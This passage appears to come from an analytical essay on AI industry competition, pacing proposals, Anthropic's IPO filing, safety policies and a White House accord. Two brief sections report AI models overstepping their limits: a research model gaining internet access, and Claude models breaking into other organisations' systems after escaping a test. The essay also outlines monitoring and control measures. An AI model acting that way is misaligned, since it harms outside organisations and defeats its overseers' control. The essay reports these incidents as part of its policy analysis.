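The heads of the other leading companies responded within two days. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, while Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said the United States could not pause because China would not.

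Developers caught in a race should welcome a rule that applies to all of them, and these executives said they did. But they endorsed only a proposal, at a time when the administration had largely resisted binding regulation. If they thought a binding limit was unlikely, they could support one without expecting to have to obey it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that developers can change the odds by training models carefully, studying how they work and holding them back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, as well as evaluators inside the companies. The legislation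 would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing more generally.

Amodei's case for continuing depends heavily on that optimism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it, and that he has to believe it because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the whole field. If he is wrong about how small the risks can become, Anthropic would be making a dangerous mistake even without rivals.

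### Optimism, habit and fears that nobody feels

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the reasons people give are the main ones. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that money and rivalry matter to some extent. An engineer may believe that AI will probably kill everyone but that resigning would hardly change the odds, and the job pays a six- or seven-figure salary. They quote Musk, who said in June 2025 that AI was happening with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that he would like to be alive to see it even if it turned out badly, which sounds more like curiosity than greed or fear of a competitor.

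Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on ordinary optimism. People who found ambitious companies tend to overestimate their chances, and those who expected alignment to be extremely hard did not found OpenAI. They compare the developers to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' specific warnings and puts the chance of trouble at 20 per cent at worst. People may give such a number only because they cannot deny a risk but do not want to cause alarm.

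People also get used to danger. Structural engineers generally aim to keep the chance of a bridge failing seriously in fifty years below 1 in 100,000. Amodei once put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and stressed that this left a 75 to 90 per cent chance that everything would go fine. His lower figure is 10,000 times the engineers' limit. The comparison is inexact because engineers calculate their figure from long experience, while AI developers are guessing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that having to guess is another reason for concern.

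For more than two decades, patients died under anaesthesia at over a hundred times today's rate. Anaesthetists had studied the problem, but their death rate looked low beside those of other medical procedures, so they grew used to the deaths and saw each one as an unavoidable misfortune. Simple monitoring standards later prevented most of them. The old rate stayed high without any pressure from rivals, and AI developers could become complacent in the same way if they compare their risk estimates mainly with one another's.

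Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many executives do not feel the fears they express. A person can accept an argument that everyone may die without imagining the deaths of friends and children. They cite a remark, made before one leading company was founded, that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. They think such talk made people sound visionary and sometimes helped them raise money.

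Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this explanation is partly guesswork, although they had spoken to many of the founders before the companies existed. It is also hard to refute, because it can explain an executive's calm as habituation and worry as insincerity. Coxon agrees that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the danger, but he says that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public. This contradicts part of the explanation, because people exaggerating their fears to impress others would express more fear in public.

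If the fears are abstract, a vivid accident should change more minds than another argument. The Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei, which fits this prediction. But he also learned something new from it about how AI agents behave, so his change of mind does not show that his earlier fears were shallow.

Yudkowsky and Soares are especially sceptical of people who say they must build AI before China does. They note that developers did not give that reason when OpenAI began in 2015, and argue that someone who dreaded either side building it would at least raise the idea of a treaty. But a reason can become important after a project has started, and Chinese companies are much stronger competitors now than they were then. Amodei has since proposed seeking agreements with China, though he wants to keep limiting its access to advanced chips.

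Amodei's interest in curing disease seems to be older than the commercial race. He trained as a biologist and says he went into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. However, this motive does not explain why a company would hurry to automate AI research instead of concentrating on medicine. Amodei would need to believe that more general AI was the quickest route to cures and that the time saved was worth the added danger.

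Companies may also rush even when no one values speed for its own sake. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as "roon", as saying that betting on AGI has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success, and that organisations converge on bringing AGI about faster, whatever their original goals. If investors and talented staff keep moving to the companies that advance fastest, cautious companies will shrink even if most people in the industry would like to slow down.

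### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics have suggested that the leading companies want to slow down because they are already ahead. If a leader is 12 points ahead of a follower on some measure of capability, and gains 3 points a month while the follower gains 5, the follower will catch up in six months. A rule that limits both to 2 points a month would keep the leader 12 points ahead. Safety requirements could have a similar effect, since a large company can more easily afford the staff and security needed to accommodate outside evaluators.

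The New Indian Express connects this suspicion with the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries generally obtain the regulation that governs them and benefit from it. Trump had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. Stigler would answer that they seek rules that hurt their competitors more. Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the proposed slowdown is a safety pause or a strategic retreat. A promise that everyone will slow down could reassure investors worried about an expensive race, as well as people worried about disaster.

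The *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper owned by the Communist Party, made a similar criticism on China's behalf. Alberto quotes its view that Amodei's proposal aims to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance. The newspaper has an interest in discrediting American restrictions. But Amodei does want the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China, partly through export controls. Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt an offer of cooperation that would leave their country permanently behind.

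The explanation is less convincing within the American industry. Employees of Meta and Thinking Machines signed the July statement, and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, although their companies would have the most to lose from a rule that kept companies in their current positions. But Musk's endorsement was three words long and committed him to nothing. A wish to protect the leading companies also wouldn't explain why Coxon gave up his shares, or why employees with valuable shares would tell Axios that their company's best models might be too dangerous to sell.

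A company can also propose the same rule out of self-interest or sincere concern. Even a company that truly feared disaster would prefer a rule that preserved its lead. The critics' argument is a good reason to examine how a rule would affect smaller companies and other countries, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

### Telling sincerity from strategy

A statement is weak evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would have made it too. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If 90 per cent of sincere companies and 70 per cent of strategic ones would endorse pacing, an endorsement should raise the observer's estimate that the company is sincere only from 50 to 56 per cent. If 60 per cent of sincere companies but only 10 per cent of strategic ones would hold back a profitable model while their rivals released theirs, seeing a company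 do so should raise the estimate from 50 to 86 per cent.

Lobbying can reveal more than essays, because a company usually lobbies on rules it might have to obey. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told his followers that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to pursue the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company might have good reasons to oppose one badly written bill, so a pattern across many bills would be better evidence.

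The terms of a slowdown that a company proposes can also help reveal its motives. A leading company that offered to wait while its rivals caught up, as the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would be giving up something valuable, while one that asked for equal limits on everyone would be keeping its lead. Another clue would be whether a company still supported a slowdown after a rival overtook it.

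Private records could help show whether executives' public warnings come from fear or a desire for publicity. If executives also warned their own boards about extinction and planned releases accordingly, their public warnings would be more credible. If they privately discussed the warnings mainly as a way to attract investors or burden competitors, the critics would have a much stronger case. Even honest records would not rule out self-deception, since executives may have persuaded themselves first.

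A company that says only competition prevents it from slowing down could promise to slow down if its rivals did too. It could name the rivals, state how much they would have to slow down, and let outside evaluators check that everyone had complied. If the rivals accepted these terms, a company that had been telling the truth would have no reason to refuse to slow down.

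## What AI companies have done under competition

A company has more to lose by slowing down when it earns more and when a rival could take its customers sooner. Outsiders mostly had to guess at both until October 2026, when Anthropic published its IPO filing. The filing is useful evidence because American law punishes companies that mislead investors, though it also encourages them to list every danger they can think of.

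### The money at stake

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering to date, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Less than a year earlier, a private funding round had valued it at $300 billion, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This fivefold increase matches one step on Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder.

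Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). By the end of October, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but about $72 billion of this was an accounting effect, because the notes Anthropic had promised to convert into shares rose in value with the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the business profitable and notes that it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

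OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. Investors valued it at $852 billion in the spring, according to TechYes' *Anthropic has officially filed to go public* (2026), and Anthropic overtook it in May with a funding round at a $965 billion valuation.

These sums show the size of the reward but not the prize gap. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic, told reporters he expected most of the value to go to "whoever is at the frontier", but several companies could be at the frontier at once. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, published by TechCentral.ie, reports that no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and that models anyone can download trail the best ones by only about four months. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024.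 The large reward for being ahead therefore seems to last only a short time.

Anthropic earned more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter from models less than six months old. A company with such short-lived products would lose customers quickly if it stopped releasing new ones while its rivals carried on. It might lose far less business if a common rule made every company stop for six months, because customers would have nothing newer to switch to and most would presumably keep paying for what they had.

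Anthropic has also promised to spend $417 billion or more on computing power since late 2025, according to TechCentral.ie, while BOL News gives a total of nearly $900 billion. The totals differ partly because some contracts can be cancelled. Even the smaller one is about five years' revenue at October's rate. Like the bidders in Shubik's dollar auction, Anthropic must pay most of this whether or not it wins. But the contracts do not require it to build stronger models, since it could use the same chips to serve customers or study safety.

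Anthropic seems able to afford a short delay in releasing a model. Its annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October. If a delay postponed similar growth by one month, the company would collect about $830 million less in each later month, or $10 billion over a year, which it could cover from its cash. This estimate leaves out customers who would switch to a rival and never return, and losing them is probably what worries the company most.

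### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic warns investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals, TechCentral.ie reports. The company also admits that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires judgement, and that it may judge wrongly, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The Greek site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* highlights another warning, that competitive pressure could draw Anthropic away from its mission.

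The clearest case of a principle already putting an AI company's revenue at risk is Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic expects the dispute might lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. The refusal is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up money, but Anthropic did not have to slow its research to do so.

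Mowshowitz reads the filing as a refusal by the company to slow down alone. He also finds that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei has asked for a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would limit something his company tells investors it needs.

Anthropic also warns that a serious accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and strict regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore has a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful. But as in Gan's model, a company that slows down bears all the disadvantages of its caution and shares the benefits with everyone else.

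Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so investors should not read them as forecasts or confessions. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose many risks. Even so, Anthropic's risk section is far longer than the 38 pages SpaceX used when it listed in June. David Hsu, a management professor, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

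Those investors will have little power to make Anthropic hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board. Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance profit against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Shareholders could make it harder for the company to raise more money by selling their shares, but they could not remove the founders for being too careful. If Anthropic races, that will be its founders' decision, even if they feel that competition leaves them little choice.

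### Signs of haste

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them recalled that some dangerous capabilities became apparent only after two months. Some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition. OpenAI disputed that safety had suffered and said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can speed up known tests, but it is less clear that it can replace the weeks people need to think of dangers nobody has looked for.

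Days later, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

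The clause makes some sense when a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for a weapon, because OpenAI then protects few people by refusing to give the same instructions. The reasoning works badly for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system would add to the danger from the first. If every company had a similar clause, one careless release could also lower standards across the industry. The clause only permits a change and is not evidence that OpenAI has made one.

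Anthropic weakened a safety promise in February 2026. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it had committed to pausing development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. According to the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself on. The post is hostile to the company and links the change to its growing value, which was around $4 billion when it made the promise.

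That link is an inference, but Anthropic's new policy does refer to the rest of the industry. Another blog post, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), reports that Anthropic thinks some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action. The policy also introduces risk reports every three to six months, with room for outside review. Anthropic has therefore promised to reveal more about the danger but has dropped its promise to pause because of it. That earlier promise was easy to make in 2023, when the models were weak and the company had little revenue to lose.

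The evidence about GPT-6 Astra is mostly about timing. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, three days before its chief scientist warned against scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to wait. BOL News cites an estimate by the expenses company Ramp that Astra took about 13 per cent of business spending on AI in September, against about 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. But nobody at OpenAI has publicly given competition as the reason for the release date, and the release and the warning are not strictly inconsistent, since a company could believe that a finished model was safe enough to sell but that its successors would not be.

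### Promises to shrink the prize

A company can also try to weaken a race by giving away part of what it would win. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

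OpenAI has promised that if a rival that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it. If every developer made this promise and believed the others, falling behind would be much less alarming. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets these conditions. The promise is also hard to apply when several companies are almost level, because each could expect the others to stop and help. By 2026, the heads of several companies thought extremely capable AI was near, and OpenAI was still competing with all of them.

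In 2019, OpenAI created a company to raise money and limited what its investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could become no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. The cap was a weak restraint on racing because it took effect only after investors had become very rich, the non-profit would still gain if OpenAI won, and it did not limit power or fame.

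Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would replace its cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares. He said the old structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but did not in a world with many strong AGI companies. OpenAI completed the change that October. The non-profit kept control and about 26 per cent of the business, with a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Investors who can earn unlimited returns from a rival have little reason to accept limited ones, so it is difficult for one company to cap returns by itself.

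*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies across the industry promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for example those above 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Such a promise should be easy to obtain early, while profits on that scale look unlikely. But it would not affect today's competition, because 1 per cent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, many times Anthropic's entire revenue.

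Even a clause that took effect at once would have to take a large share of the winner's gains to stop a race. In the earlier example of two firms, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. If the winner gave away half of everything above 20, it would keep 60. Two careful firms could then expect 40 each, but a hasty firm facing a careful rival could expect 50.4. The firms would still be in a prisoner's dilemma unless the winner gave away more than about 92 per cent of everything above 20. The clause is better suited to its main purpose of sharing the wealth from AI.

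### Delays and pauses

The same companies have sometimes held back. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By then, OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Anthropic was willing to wait while releasing Claude might have sped up the competition, but not after other companies had already sped it up.

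Executives feel the pressure of competition even when a delay is short. In February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team feared that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. They offered to work through the night and finish testing within 72 hours. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told them they would not do a good job that way, and they took almost a week. They found the model less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Amodei called even this brief delay "painful". At the time, he was about to close an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

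In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos from the public, the first it had openly judged too risky for general release. Nolan (2026) writes in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the decision could benefit the company in the long run. Anthropic's valuation rose from around $380 billion at the time to $965 billion in less than two months, so the decision did not visibly frighten investors. It may have impressed them by advertising how capable the model was. A company can also keep training its next model while withholding a finished one.

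OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and reward, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

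These pauses contradict the strongest form of the race argument, in which no company can ever stop unless its rivals do, because OpenAI interrupted some of its most valuable work without a common rule. However, 11 days is short even compared with the four months by which downloadable models trail the leaders. OpenAI also used the second pause to repair a failure of containment, which does not commit it to slower development. Under the common rule in Gan's model, by contrast, the firms would take more than four extra years.

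Altman also said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Shares in AI companies fell in the days after Altman and other executives called for a slowdown. The delay postpones a large source of money and may spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it does not directly slow the company's research.

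Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could help to show whether a company had really slowed down, but their job would be difficult. Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that companies run thousands of partly independent AI agents and that their models now reveal less of their reasoning. Some people also distrust the evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share some of its funders. A company could therefore keep its promise and still leave outsiders unsure what it was building.

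### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals adopt it to avoid losing staff or customers. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that when recruits join because of a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

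This could work well where safety also makes a better product. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can understand and control. The head of the insurer AIG told Bloomberg Businessweek that he chose Anthropic for its trustworthiness and its accuracy in citing data. But customers pay for accuracy because they benefit from it themselves. They have much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a catastrophe, which is the protection a shared hazard requires.

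Mowshowitz has several objections. A recruit might praise a practice only to please a new employer, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters. He also thinks the best standards Anthropic has reached are far too low for superintelligence. And a race to the top does not require a company to build the most capable models, since it can set an example from second place.

Safety policies are the best evidence for Amodei's claim. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. But governments had been asking for them, and the research organisation METR had promoted the idea, so the companies may not have been responding to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic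 have also weakened their policies in some respects, OpenAI by adding its clause about rivals and Anthropic by dropping its commitment to pause.

Other practices spread less evenly. Leading companies had usually published a safety report with each major model, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing its report, and xAI released Grok 4 that July without one. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, OpenAI soon reached its own agreement. OpenAI said the agreement included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it may have copied part of Anthropic's position while taking the business Anthropic had lost.

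In these cases, rivals most readily copied practices that required them to give up little time or revenue. Publishing a policy is easy, and promising access to evaluators was easy enough that Altman did it within two days of Amodei. There are too few cases to establish a rule, and Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A list of those sacrifices, with the dates on which rivals made similar ones, would test his claim better than his memory of what recruits told other companies. He acknowledged the main difficulty when he told Bloomberg Businessweek that "you can't really fight the market head-on."

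### The White House accord

A formal agreement could spread a practice without relying on example. On 29 September 2026, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of controls they accepted:

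1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should also prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

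The emphasis on hacking reflects recent accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the text does not appoint a common auditor or specify how auditors should test a model. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and the public would have trouble comparing companies' results.

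The accord also doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. OpenAI happened not to be training its most capable models on the day Brockman signed, because its September pause had two days left. The accord would have allowed it to train all of them at full speed.

The accord may still prove useful. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law later (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Auditors who learn to inspect a company's controls could later learn to check its pace.

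### The comparison nobody can make

Measuring how much of this behaviour comes from rivalry would require observing the same companies without rivals. The closest case is OpenAI in 2022 and early 2023, when it had fewer strong competitors. It spent six months testing GPT-4 in that period, and by 2025 it had more competitors and tested faster. But by then it also had better tools, different staff, more customers and several more years of experience with models that had not caused a disaster, and any of these could have shortened the tests.

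Anthropic's history doesn't show how an AI company would act without competition either, because its founders left OpenAI to start it and it has always had a rival. Without one, it might have waited longer to release Claude. It might still have hurried, whether to speed up the medical cures Amodei hopes for or because it needed money to cover its expenses.

Researchers could learn more by comparing models within each company, as Hill and Stein compared proteins. For every model, including unreleased ones, they would need to know when training finished, how long testers had, what the testers found, and whether managers expected a rival to release something soon. If models of similar danger were consistently tested for less time when a rival's launch was near, competition would be the most likely reason. The companies already hold most of this information, and evaluators with an employee's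 access could collect it. Researchers would learn what happens when a rival draws closer, but they would still have no example of a frontier AI company without competitors.
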